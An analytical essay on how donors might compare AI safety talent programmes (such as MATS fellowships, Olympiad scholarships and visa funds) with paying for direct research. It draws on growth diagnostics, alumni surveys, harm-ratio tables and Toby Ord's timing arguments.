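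Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows how to tell whether a constraint binds. Both countries were growing slowly and had low savings and poorly educated workforces. If a shortage of savings were holding a country back, borrowers would compete for them and interest rates would be high. Brazil had the highest real lending rates of 16 Latin American countries in October 2001, and El Salvador had the lowest. El Salvador's banks had so much spare money that they were lending to firms in neighbouring countries.

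Returns to education followed the same pattern. The increase in earnings from an extra year of schooling was among the highest in Latin America for Brazil, but below the regional average for El Salvador. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a sudden increase in educated workers in El Salvador would mainly lower the return to education. They thought the country lacked profitable new things to produce after its cotton industry disappeared and coffee fell into crisis.

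AI safety in 2025 and 2026 looks like El Salvador for juniors and Brazil for supervisors, because many trained juniors could not find a post while employers were searching for people to supervise them. The comparison also suggests that publicity that attracts more beginners may worsen the shortage of supervisors, if the same experienced people have to read the applications. But salaries are a poorer guide to scarcity in AI safety than interest rates are in the market for loans. A non-profit may keep its salaries low because its donors dislike high ones, so modest pay for supervisors wouldn't prove that supervisors are plentiful. Waiting times, unfilled posts and the number of employers pursuing the same person are probably better evidence.

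The Dominican Republic grew fast for about a decade despite weak institutions and modest reforms, which suggests that the deep causes of a problem don't always have to be fixed first. Much of the growth came from tourism and from factories that made goods for export under special rules. Closed resorts could pay for their own security and infrastructure, so tourism could grow before the whole country was safe and well governed. A research organisation can similarly work around immigration law by opening an office where the researchers already live.

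The growth ended in a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues think that weak institutions became more costly as the economy grew and may eventually have become the binding constraint. A donor who works around a deeper cause should therefore check periodically whether that cause has become the binding constraint.

Valerie Mercer-Blackman writes in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom produces priorities in practice, because almost every issue turns out to be a major constraint in some context. AI safety may be an example, since people have reported shortages of managers, security specialists, operations staff, policy experts and grantmakers at about the same time. Hausmann would presumably answer that different constraints have different symptoms. *What do people make of growth diagnostics* quotes him comparing the method to a doctor's differential diagnosis, in which symptoms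 help to rule out causes. But this works only if someone looks for evidence against each supposed shortage, and employers rarely do so for the posts they are trying to fill.

### Grantmakers and prizes

In 2026, with a great deal of money expected from Anthropic's founders, some people in AI safety argued that hiring more grantmakers would not solve the underlying problem. They saw the shortage of grantmakers as a symptom of a funding mechanism in which a few people decide in advance whom to pay. A grantmaker can investigate only so many proposals a year, so tripling the number of grantmakers might triple the amount funders could give away, but that amount would still depend on labour.

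The proposed alternative is to pay for results. A funder announces what it wants and how much it will pay, and anyone may try to produce it. The usual example is the Ansari X Prize, which promised $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed spacecraft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered and spent more than $100 million in total before one won in 2004. Similarly, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2007 to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suggestions for AI safety include a prize of $100 million or more and smaller bounties for specific results, such as reproducing a paper's central claim.

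These may not have a more lasting effect than hiring a grantmaker. A prize ends when somebody wins it, though the winners may go on to build something. The organisations a grantmaker helps to start can carry on if she resigns.

Money can change the supposed deeper cause much more readily than it can change immigration law, because a funder can announce a bounty next week without having to persuade legislators.

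Bounties take a lot of expert time to judge. Suppose a funder offers 100 bounties of $100,000, or $10 million in all, and each attracts ten serious entries. If an expert needs two days to assess an entry, the thousand entries take 2,000 days, which is about nine people's work for a year. The bounties would therefore distribute just over $1 million per year of expert labour, whereas lukeprog expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in her first year. On these figures, bounties need far more labour per dollar than ordinary grants, and that labour has to come from the experienced people the field lacks.

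The result would be very different for a mathematical proof that software can check, since a thousand entries would take hardly any staff time to review. Most of what funders want from AI safety research is harder to check. Todd's doubts about paying outsiders to work on AI risk also apply to prizes.

Supporters count the $100 million that the X Prize teams spent as a tenfold return on the prize money. That makes sense if the teams would otherwise have done nothing useful. But if 26 teams of safety researchers spend two years on the same problem, the field may lose 25 other projects. A prize also pays only at the end, so researchers without savings may be unable to compete.

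Bounties therefore seem worth trying where submissions are easy to check and the likely entrants work outside the field. For anything else, the funder still needs someone with judgement, and hiring another grantmaker is sensible even if it only treats a symptom. Each grantmaker could also handle more applications by using standard terms and making decisions in batches, as start-up accelerators do.

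### The institutional critique

The wider version of the objection is known as the institutional critique of effective altruism. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made it in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of a book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. She complained that he proposed to treat the symptoms of global inequality while ignoring the "deep sources of global misery", including debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour. She argued that the movement calculates what one more donor or doctor can add, assuming that everyone else will carry on as usual, so it never has to consider how a community, a class or a state might change things.

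Srinivasan accepted that the movement's principles didn't force it to be so conservative, and that it could in theory support an anti-capitalist revolution. She doubted that it would, because of how it compares options. MacAskill had calculated that an Oxford student of politics, philosophy and economics with political ambitions had about a one in thirty chance of becoming an MP, and valued the student's attempt at £8 million. That figure relies on a long record of earlier students. No such record exists for reorganising society, so a would-be revolutionary can't produce a comparable figure.

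In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Brian Berkey (2017) attributes versions of the institutional critique to writers including the philosopher Iason Gabriel and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton. He replies that no version is both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism's core commitments. If critics mean that reforming institutions would do more good, effective altruists should agree as soon as the evidence supports it, and might even have to spend most of their money on reform. If critics mean that people should pursue reform even when its chances are minimal and they could certainly help someone now, they have to deny that a low chance of success weakens the reason to try, which Berkey finds implausible. The introduction to a Knowledge at Wharton interview with him gives the example of a doctor who could treat a wounded soldier instead of just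 protesting against the war.

Berkey also notes that effective altruists already fund work on existential risk, which may have a low chance of success but an enormous benefit if it succeeds. They can hardly reject institutional reform just because it is unlikely to succeed. He suspects that many of the critics would think existential risk work misguided, and says it is unclear what principle would justify favouring one kind of unlikely project over the other. Srinivasan seems to have this problem, since she mocks the tiny probabilities in existential risk work and then complains that the movement neglects revolution.

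Berkey's reply is a strong defence of principles, but it leaves open whether people apply them well. *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection* restates the critique to argue that effective altruists ignore relevant evidence about how social systems work, and so reach the wrong answers about what is effective. This complaint is compatible with everything Berkey says about the core commitments.

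The evidence for talent programmes, especially Open Philanthropy's career surveys, may credit the programmes with careers that also depended on new jobs being created. Suppose a government sets up an AI safety institute with 50 posts, and a fellowship's graduates fill 20 of them. If a survey asked those graduates what had mattered most, they would probably name the fellowship, and few would mention the legislation that created their jobs. A donor who relied on the survey would conclude that the fellowship had done well and might fund a second one, even though there were no new posts for its graduates to fill. The donor could look for this mistake by checking whether the fellowship's graduates found jobs at the same rate in years when few new posts opened.

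## Whether the people helped go on to reduce existential risk

Every graduate of a fellowship could find a job without doing anything to reduce existential risk. Some may go into banking, and others may join companies trying to build more powerful AI as fast as they can, which could make the risk worse. How likely a person is to reduce the risk depends heavily on which barrier the donor removed.

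Poverty, bad schools and closed borders keep capable people out of almost every kind of skilled work. People who get past these general barriers go into medicine, business, engineering and many other fields. Other barriers are specific to one field. For example, someone with a good career may never have heard of AI safety, or may be unable to find a supervisor for a first project in it. Removing barriers like these mainly changes who enters the field.

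The twenty-person fellowship described earlier spent $1 million and brought three people into the field who would not otherwise have entered it. Suppose another donor spends $1 million on university scholarships for twenty poor students, and eight of them become scientists only because of the money. That would be an excellent result for a scholarship. But if one scientist in 500 works on an existential risk, the scholarships produce 8 ÷ 500 = 0.016 careers in direct work, and the fellowship produces nearly 190 times as many. To match the fellowship, three of the eight scientists would have to go into the field.

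These figures are invented, but real ones would probably show a big gap too. Two good programmes might differ tenfold in what it costs to change a career. The share of those careers that go to existential risk can differ by a factor of hundreds, so it usually decides the comparison. (A donor who also cares about science or poverty has other reasons to fund the scholarships.)

### What happens to gifted students from poor countries

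General barriers do seem to waste a lot of talent, and some of the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six school students to this yearly contest, where they try to solve six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42.

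The two economists looked up which contestants later took a doctorate in mathematics, how much each had published by 2015 and how often other mathematicians had cited that work. To hold talent equal, they compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had competed in the same year and got the same score. By talent they mean the ability to solve problems as a teenager, whatever mix of gift and practice produced it. The score does predict later work, as each extra point is associated with 2.6 per cent more publications.

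Contestants from low-income countries had 34 per cent fewer publications and 56 per cent fewer citations than equally talented contestants from high-income countries. They were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to get one from a leading university. Contestants from middle-income countries fell in between.

The headline percentages slightly overstate the gap if read literally, though it is large either way. The 34 per cent is a difference of 0.337 in the logarithm of one plus the number of publications, which works out at about 29 per cent fewer. The same conversion would turn 56 per cent into about 43.

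Poverty may not explain all of it. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that students in poorer countries may care less about mathematics for its own sake and enter contests to get into a good university. These students may also train harder for the Olympiad, in which case they have less underlying ability than students from rich countries with the same score, though rich countries presumably have better training camps. Agarwal and Gaule also searched for the medallists online and found no sign that those from poorer countries had gone into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry instead.

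If contestants from low- and middle-income countries had published at the rate of those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10 per cent more papers and received 17 per cent more citations. Agarwal and Gaule could not estimate what closing that gap would cost. They expect a few fellowships for exceptional students to be fairly cheap, and improving universities in poor countries to be expensive. Newcomers might also displace other researchers, as happened to some American mathematicians when Soviet ones arrived after 1991.

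Donors also can't tell from a gap between two groups how much of it money can close. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one remedy. National Olympiad organisations nominated 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries. The economists randomly assigned each student to either an 18-week advanced course in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) or independent study with equivalent materials.

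Students assigned to the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher in the final exam, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Roughly half of those assigned barely took part. Among students who engaged fully, the estimated gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. For this second estimate, the economists used the random assignment to separate the effect of taking part from existing differences between students who take part and those who don't. This method assumes that the offer of a place affects scores only through participation.

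A donor who pays for every place in advance should expect the smaller gain. Background characteristics explained only about a tenth of the variation in engagement, so the organisers could hardly have saved money by identifying the students who would engage and funding only them. The outcome was an exam a few months later, which is only indirect evidence about the students' careers.

### Scholarships and the last step into the field

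Agarwal and Gaule have started a charity based on this research, the Global Talent Fund, which they describe in *The Talent Equation* (2025). The fund supports organisations in more than 30 countries, and its Backing Invisible Geniuses programme gives Olympiad medallists scholarships, mentors and research opportunities. The potential pool is big, given that Africa has produced three gold medallists at the mathematical Olympiad, compared with Romania's 86.

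The fund has a strong case for searching among teenagers. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) reports that medallists at the international science Olympiads, only about 1,000 students a year, go on to win 10 per cent of the world's most prestigious science prizes. Three in 100 gold medallists in mathematics win a major prize. If a few people contribute as disproportionately to direct work as they do to science, a donor would want some of these medallists to do it.

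No one seems to have measured how many of the people helped go on to reduce existential risk. Perhaps one or two thousand people work on AI safety, out of several million researchers worldwide, so the average researcher has less than a one in a thousand chance of working on it. Mathematicians are surely more likely than average to choose AI safety, and Jacob Tsimerman is founding an institute that aims to hire dozens of them. But trading firms and AI companies also want mathematicians and can pay them more. Even if a medallist were twenty times as likely as other researchers to choose AI safety, the chance would be at most around one in fifty.

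A donor can raise that chance without paying for the scholarship. Suppose a scholarship fund supports 200 medallists, and a donor spends $100,000 on a summer school that introduces them to AI risk. If two of them enter the field as a result, the donor has paid $50,000 per career, compared with about $333,000 for the fellowship. Other funders have already paid to remove the general barrier, so the donor pays only to remove the specific one. However, the recruits may be teenagers who are years from doing useful research.

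People helped by a programme in the right field may still not go on to reduce existential risk. The Horizon Institute places people with technical knowledge in American policy jobs, and *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (Hazell, 2025) recommended it to donors. Michael Dickens, a reader who had looked into the programme, accepted that its fellows were talented and got important posts, but doubted that they would use those posts to reduce existential risk. He had found little public work by them to suggest that they would.

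A grantmaker, tlevin, replied that public output is a poor test of such a programme, and that a better test is where fellows end up and how good they are. This is a reasonable way to judge talent, since a congressional aide can't publish most of her work. But it doesn't answer Dickens's objection, because an excellent aide can spend all her time on issues unrelated to existential risk, such as farm subsidies.

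### Where MATS fellows go

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, asked under the same post what funders were developing the talent for. She thought recruiting for Anthropic was bad, and said it wouldn't surprise her if the return on talent programmes were negative.

She worries about capabilities work, which is research that makes AI systems more powerful. If a fellowship teaches someone to train large models who then uses that skill to speed up AI, the donor may have left safety researchers with less time. Dickens called this a legitimate concern. He said that 80 per cent of MATS alumni were working on safety and 10 per cent on capabilities. He thought 10 per cent was too high, but that the programme still did more good than harm.

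The fellowship's own published figure for capabilities work is much lower. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports on a survey from early to mid-2024 of people who had taken part in the first four programmes. Richards gives the main results in a summary:

| Current work | Share of 72 respondents |
|---|---|
| Employed or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% |
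| Employed or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% |

One respondent in 72 is 1.4 per cent, but elsewhere in the analysis the number of alumni who chose the capabilities answer is three, which would be about 4 per cent. Non-response adds more uncertainty. The response rate was 46 per cent, so about 85 alumni didn't reply, and someone who had gone to work on capabilities might well prefer not to tell an AI safety charity. If a tenth of those 85 had gone to work on capabilities, the true share would be around 6 per cent.

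MATS gave a similar figure when it invited applications for summer 2026, reporting that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10 per cent had co-founded AI safety start-ups. The start-up figure is separate from Dickens's 10 per cent. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, has since written that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, the same ratio as 80 to 10. Since Kidd has every reason to want a high ratio, his 8 to 1 is safer to use than the survey's ratio of about 56 to 1.

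Data on other fellowships are rougher. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and finds that around 80 per cent still work in AI safety. The author calls this result directional. He later told a reader that he had judged by eye what counted as AI safety, and that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

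The share can also be lower soon after a programme ends. In one MATS extension, 36 fellows continued their research. About five months after it ended, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some related work, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

None of these counts is as good as a donor would want. According to an analysis of a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful people. The analysis also lists nearly all respondents from one recent cohort under both AI safety organisations and frontier laboratories, so its categories don't help distinguish the two kinds of work. In September 2026 MATS advertised for someone to fix the problem, and wrote in the advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

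### How much harm would cancel the good

Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does. Call this *h*, measured against the good that one safety researcher does. If *h* is 0.5, two capabilities researchers cancel one safety researcher. The net effect of a group of alumni is then:

number in safety − *h* × number in capabilities

In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, which puts *h* between 0.1 and 0.2. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things with little bearing on the danger, such as image generation, and that safety research has more easy problems left. Kidd now thinks the break-even point is probably closer to a hundred capabilities researchers for each safety researcher (an *h* of 0.01), though he doesn't consider ten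 crazy.

One supporter of MATS argued from the relative sizes of the capabilities and safety fields. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers (made-up numbers), a programme that added 500 people to each field would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This is an improvement only if the ratio is what matters.

Suppose, as a simple case, that dangerous AI arrives once the world has done a fixed amount of capabilities work. Doubling the number of capabilities researchers would then halve the time left, and so halve the safety research people can finish in that time. In a field of 1,000, one more safety researcher raises the amount of safety research completed by 0.1 per cent. One more capabilities researcher among 10,000 lowers it by 0.01 per cent. It therefore takes ten more capabilities researchers to cancel one more safety researcher, so *h* is 0.1, within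 the range MATS gave in 2023.

*h* would be lower if computing power limits AI progress more than researchers do. It would be higher if adding people can't speed up safety research much, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the last. A critic of such models gave an extreme example in which 100 capabilities researchers cause a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers have found a plan. Lost time can outweigh the benefit of extra staff, and Kidd's figures don't rule this out, because they are guesses and Kidd's programme looks better when *h* is low.

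People also dispute who counts as a safety researcher. Dickens said that 27 per cent of MATS alumni worked at AI companies, and that safety work there made him nervous, though he guessed it was still positive overall. Critics argue that research which makes today's models more obedient also makes them easier to sell, and so speeds up AI without solving how to control much more capable systems. If the 27 per cent includes everyone in capabilities, a critic who counts all of them as speeding up AI would count 63 of every 100 alumni as working in safety.

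The table gives the net effect of 100 alumni, in safety researchers, under each count.

| Harm of one capabilities researcher (*h*) | 2024 survey: 78 in safety, 1.4 in capabilities | Later figures: 80 and 10 | Critic's count: 63 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (Kidd's later estimate) | 78 | 80 | 63 |
| 0.1 (low end of the 2023 estimate) | 78 | 79 | 60 |
| 0.2 (high end of the 2023 estimate) | 78 | 78 | 58 |
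| 1 | 77 | 70 | 36 |
| 5 | 71 | 30 | −72 |
| 10 | 64 | −20 | −207 |
| **Break-even value of *h*** | **56** | **8** | **2.3** |

The capabilities researchers hardly matter under any of Kidd's estimates. Even a critic who distrusts all safety work at AI companies would have to think that a typical capabilities researcher does more than twice as much harm as a safety researcher does good to conclude that MATS does harm. Some people do think so, such as those who believe that most safety research is useless. They should have a very high *h*, because its denominator, the good a safety researcher does, is tiny in their view.

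But everything MATS alumni do counts as MATS's effect in the table, and the counterfactual effect may have a different sign. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in safety and 10 in capabilities. MATS's effect depends on where those same 100 people would have gone without it.

| Without MATS | Change in safety | Change in capabilities | Break-even value of *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in safety, 20 in capabilities | +20 | −10 | None: always good |
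| 60 in safety, 10 in capabilities | +20 | 0 | None: always good |
| 60 in safety, 5 in capabilities | +20 | +5 | 4 |
| 78 in safety, 2 in capabilities | +2 | +8 | 0.25 |

In the first row, MATS diverts people from capabilities work, so the programme looks better the more harmful that work is. In the last row, nearly all the safety researchers would have done safety work anyway, and MATS's main effect is that eight more people work on capabilities. The programme would then do net harm at any *h* above 0.25, which is just above the top of the 2023 estimate.

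The evidence counts against the last row, though not decisively. In 2023 the typical MATS fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth were undergraduates. MATS inferred that most would have ended up working on AI anyway. It also paid much less than an industry internship and expected applicants to know the basics of AI safety already, which should deter people who only want a well-paid laboratory job.

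However, Kidd also says that MATS puts more emphasis on accelerating people than on converting them. He says that without MATS, most fellows would be junior researchers who move to a research hub, apply for funding and hope a mentor answers their emails. If he is right, much of the benefit is that good mentors save fellows time and improve their work.

A trial like the one with Olympiad students could show where fellows would otherwise have gone. Some readers with a background in global health have suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round and follow everyone for several years. Kidd objects that the mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort would waste their time when there may be only a few years left. It would be easier to find out what became of the applicants who just missed a place, and how many now work on capabilities.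 Comparing them with fellows would overstate MATS's effect a little, since those who got in were presumably somewhat better, but would still be far more informative than another alumni survey.

### The founding of the AI companies

Kidd's ratios compare typical researchers, but the most serious criticism of early talent programmes concerns a few highly atypical people. A reader of Bergal's case for capacity-building observed that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all, loosely speaking, came out of efforts to get people interested in existential risk. The reader thought that, if those companies count, capacity-building has probably done far more harm than good so far.

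Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly must do the same for benefits. He said the same efforts had produced a community with a long public record of worrying about AI, and that the world now turns to it for ideas about what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the companies' acceleration of AI, but found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been strongly negative.

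Bergal was more confident. She doubted that, without these companies, AI would have come late enough to give society useful time to prepare. She thought a world without the movement would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them. She also argued that new talent programmes can speed up AI much less than early ones could, because so much money and talent now goes into it for commercial reasons.

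Her last point matters most to a donor, who can't undo the founding of OpenAI. One more engineer makes little difference to an industry this size, but one more founder may. Suppose a programme has 1,000 alumni, with 800 in safety and 100 in capabilities, and *h* is 0.1. The net effect is equivalent to 790 safety researchers. If one other alumnus starts a company that does as much harm as 1,000 safety researchers do good, the net effect falls to −210. Impact has heavy tails in both directions, so an estimate based on typical people misses the worst case as well as the best. Starting a leading AI company is much harder now than it was in 2015, but a programme that prides itself on producing founders should probably take the possibility seriously.

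Habryka thinks it is possible to predict which programmes will do harm. He is suspicious of those that mostly send people where they will have an incentive to build more powerful AI or to gain power themselves. He favours programmes that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By this test, a fellowship for journalists looks better than one that mainly supplies AI companies, even if the second has more impressive alumni. Bergal thinks the ratio of added safety talent to added acceleration is probably extremely favourable for most programmes, so they disagree about how much of the field a donor should avoid.

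### Visas and the speed of AI

Immigration is relevant to both questions because immigration restrictions affect people in all fields, and many of the people they keep out work on AI. Roughly half of MATS fellows are international, and visa problems have forced some safety researchers to leave Berkeley, where much of the field is based.

Some donors have tried to lower the barrier for skilled people in general. The Talent Mobility Fund is a proposal for a philanthropic fund that would help people move through existing but little-used visa routes. It would tackle obstacles such as the cost of moving, ignorance of the rules, unrecognised qualifications and poor language skills. Open Philanthropy gave $900,000 to the similarly named Fund for Global Talent Mobility, for grants to increase the use of high-skilled immigration routes into the United States. It made the grant under innovation policy,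 so reducing existential risk was presumably not the main aim.

A supporter of the Talent Mobility Fund suggested that easier migration might help with AI by securing America's lead over China. A reader answered that it could also speed up AI development and leave less time for safety work. The supporter replied that companies such as OpenAI need talented staff to make their systems safe, so the effect would depend on how seriously those companies take the risk.

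One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum went much further and proposed that people who fear AI should want to end high-skilled immigration, or at least to stop migrants from working on AI. If they think AI may kill everyone, the argument went, a temporary change to visa rules is a small price, and their reluctance suggests that they don't really believe it. Other readers had several replies:

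- A campaign like this would almost certainly fail, and would cost its supporters political goodwill.
- Officials would struggle to say what counts as AI. An economist who runs regressions could fall under the ban, since machine learning uses them too.
- Companies can hire the same people abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals did so when H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, became harder to get.
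- Safety research would lose immigrants as well.

The first reply is about whether restriction would work, so someone could accept it and still think that easier immigration does harm. The break-even ratio is more useful to a donor deciding whether to fund the Talent Mobility Fund. Suppose a campaign for easier visas lets in 1,000 more skilled workers, of whom 50 do capabilities work they couldn't have done at home and one does safety research. If *h* is 0.1, the capabilities work cancels out the work of five safety researchers, for a net loss of four. If *h* is 0.01, it cancels out the work of half a researcher, for a net gain of half. Kidd's two estimates of *h* lead to opposite conclusions here, though the difference didn't matter in practice for MATS, because a far smaller share of skilled migrants than of MATS alumni do safety research.

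Both results are tiny for 1,000 people, and one reader thought the whole effect on AI was diffuse enough to ignore. A donor who wants general immigration reform could reasonably judge that reform on its other merits.

Some people have also tried to use immigration to slow AI down. Another reader spent part of a summer looking for countries that might attract Chinese scientists and engineers but had no big AI industry for them to join. Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore seemed plausible, but few countries met all the conditions. The plan would probably also draw away people who would otherwise have gone to the United States, which would suit those who want AI to come later everywhere but not those who want America to stay ahead of China.

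A donor concerned with existential risk can avoid most of these arguments by paying only for safety researchers' visas. AI companies already have immigration lawyers and the money to pay them, so a fund open to everyone would often cover visas that an employer would have paid for anyway. A five-person non-profit may have no lawyer, and may turn down a good candidate because nobody there knows how to apply for a visa.

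## How timing changes the comparison

Removing a talent barrier can lead to research within weeks or only after years. A safety researcher whose visa arrives in January can start work in February, but a sixteen-year-old who hears about AI risk at a summer school may need six years of study before she does any research. If the danger passes or the catastrophe happens within five years, the summer school will not have reduced the risk. Paying a researcher's salary involves almost no wait, because she does the work in the year the donor pays for.

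Talent programmes take longer to pay off, so it seems sensible to fund them first and direct work later. Toby Ord gave the standard argument for this order in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014).

### Early growth and late research

Ord argues for leaving targeted research until later because people see distant dangers poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that policy mattered more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

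Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. One is what Ord calls course setting, such as noticing that a field is training the wrong specialists. Another is improving one's own abilities, since a degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. The kind closest to talent programmes is growth, which increases the labour available later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow faster because its recruits find other recruits, and Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

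But growth needs time. If a field grew by a hypothetical 20 per cent a year, it would be 44 per cent bigger after two years, about nine times as big after 12, and about 95 times as big after 25. It would probably never reach 95 times its original size. Ord expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people most likely to be interested, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

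He thought some early research was still worthwhile. Some research has to be done one stage after another, so extra people can't speed it up much. Early research can also show whether a risk is credible, and a movement that stays too abstract for too long will lose its supporters.

Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth might produce ten times as much value. He based his timing on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. On that timeline of 25 to 35 years, he recommended more work on growth, self-improvement and course setting over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that.

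That decade ended in 2024, so Ord's argument supports direct work more strongly now than when he made it. Researchers are also less nearsighted, because they can experiment on capable AI systems that didn't exist in 2014. How much the comparison has shifted towards direct work depends on how much time is left.

### Recruits and a cut-off date

Suppose a recruit begins useful work after some delay and continues until a cut-off date, after which human work no longer reduces the risk. The cut-off might come because AI systems do all the research, someone has solved the problem, or a catastrophe has happened. The recruit's useful years are then the time until the cut-off minus the delay, or zero if the delay is longer.

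If the cut-off is three years away, a graduate who needs one year of preparation can do two years of useful work before it, while a school pupil who needs four years can do none.

Nobody knows the date, so it is more realistic to give the window a yearly probability *p* of closing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it can close only at the end of a year. The chance that it is still open after a delay of *d* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *d* times, and a recruit who finds it open can expect 1 ÷ *p* years of work. This gives:

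expected useful years = (1 − *p*)^*d* ÷ *p*

If *p* is one in three, the window stays open for three years on average, which matches the fixed cut-off. The graduate again averages two useful years. The pupil now averages 0.59, or about seven months. The window has a four in five chance of closing before she is ready, but if it stays open, she can expect three years of work.

| Yearly chance that the window closes | Average time open | Useful years after a 1-year delay | Useful years after a 4-year delay | After a 4-year delay, if the cut-off is fixed at the average |
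|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3 years | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 years | 4 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 years | 9 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 5% | 20 years | 19 | 16.3 | 16 |

(The table ignores retirement. Limiting careers to 40 years would lower the figures for a 5 per cent chance by about an eighth.)

In the top row, a pupil is worth about 30 per cent as much as a graduate, so a programme for pupils would still do more per dollar if recruiting a pupil cost a fifth as much as recruiting a graduate. In the bottom row, a pupil is worth 86 per cent as much, so the delay makes little difference.

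The salary grant in the donor's original example buys five researcher-years in every row. After a one-year delay, the fellowship's three extra recruits would together provide six useful researcher-years in the top row and 57 in the bottom row, but someone would also have to fund their salaries.

The comparison so far treats every year of work as equally valuable. If Ord is right about nearsightedness, the last years before the cut-off are worth more than the earlier ones, which favours recruits who arrive in time. For policy work, the earlier years could be worth more if governments make the important decisions well before the most dangerous systems exist.

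### How soon recruits become useful

A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked Bergal whether short timelines were a reason to prefer direct work. She thought they counted somewhat against programmes for much younger people, such as high-school students. But she had seen many people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. She concluded that most capacity-building would look very good even if AI arrived very soon. Another reader said that some high-school students also start doing useful work in under a year.

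The careers she describes vary a lot more than this. Max Nadeau, who now makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, went to a retreat as a student and met someone who offered him a teaching assistant job at Redwood's bootcamp. He had three weeks to learn the material. Hobbhahn, by contrast, received *Superintelligence* in 2015 and began safety research in 2022.

Nadeau had already learned practical machine learning at college, so the retreat removed one of his last barriers, while the book removed one of Hobbhahn's first. The delay seems to depend on which barrier a donor removes as much as on the recruit's age. A visa or an introduction to an employer can produce work within weeks, but a book may take years. Bergal's impression probably also leans towards quick cases, because someone who got involved last year and needs five years to become useful can't be one of her successes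 yet.

One critic thought perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never be as good at research as the best AI systems. The critic expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already give less priority to early-career programmes.

If half of the graduates never catch up, their average falls from two useful years to one. This loss is serious, but smaller than the pupil's loss from a four-year delay when the cut-off is three years away. It is also small compared with the uncertainty about how many recruits would have entered the field anyway. The critic's date matters more than the percentage, because AI that outperforms the top experts would overtake today's senior researchers too.

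The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. AI has improved a good deal since then, so two years now looks more likely than five.

But newcomers may still be useful even if employers need fewer juniors. A reader who disagreed with the critic argued that capacity-building attracts very able people, who will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge and don't need five years of research experience. The critic accepted that five years weren't necessary, but thought newcomers still needed some minimum understanding of AI safety, because without it they would only be managing a group of AI agents, which another agent could soon do.

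The same reader also thought that most of the good people do in AI safety comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the risk, and that very little comes from research. The critic agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communication, but added that mentors gain little from working with someone who can't contribute to research, so newcomers might have fewer chances to advance.

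Policy work has a different timing problem, because a newcomer to Washington may need years to earn officials' trust. A donor who switches from research fellowships to policy fellowships may therefore avoid the risk of automation but wait longer for results. Communication looks better on both counts, since a journalist or video-maker can reach an audience within months. But Bergal notes that a few people produce most of the influential content and that most should expect little reach, so a donor would have to fund many communicators or choose very well.

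### Planning for more than one date

In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. He treated its arrival as the deadline for making AI safe. He thought it could easily take longer, but he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

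Suppose that at the end of 2026, a donor thinks the cut-off is equally likely to come at the end of 2028 or the end of 2038. Planning for the average date, the end of 2033, gives the wrong answer.

| Cut-off at the end of | Useful years after a 1-year delay | Useful years after a 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 0 |
| 2033 | 6 | 3 |
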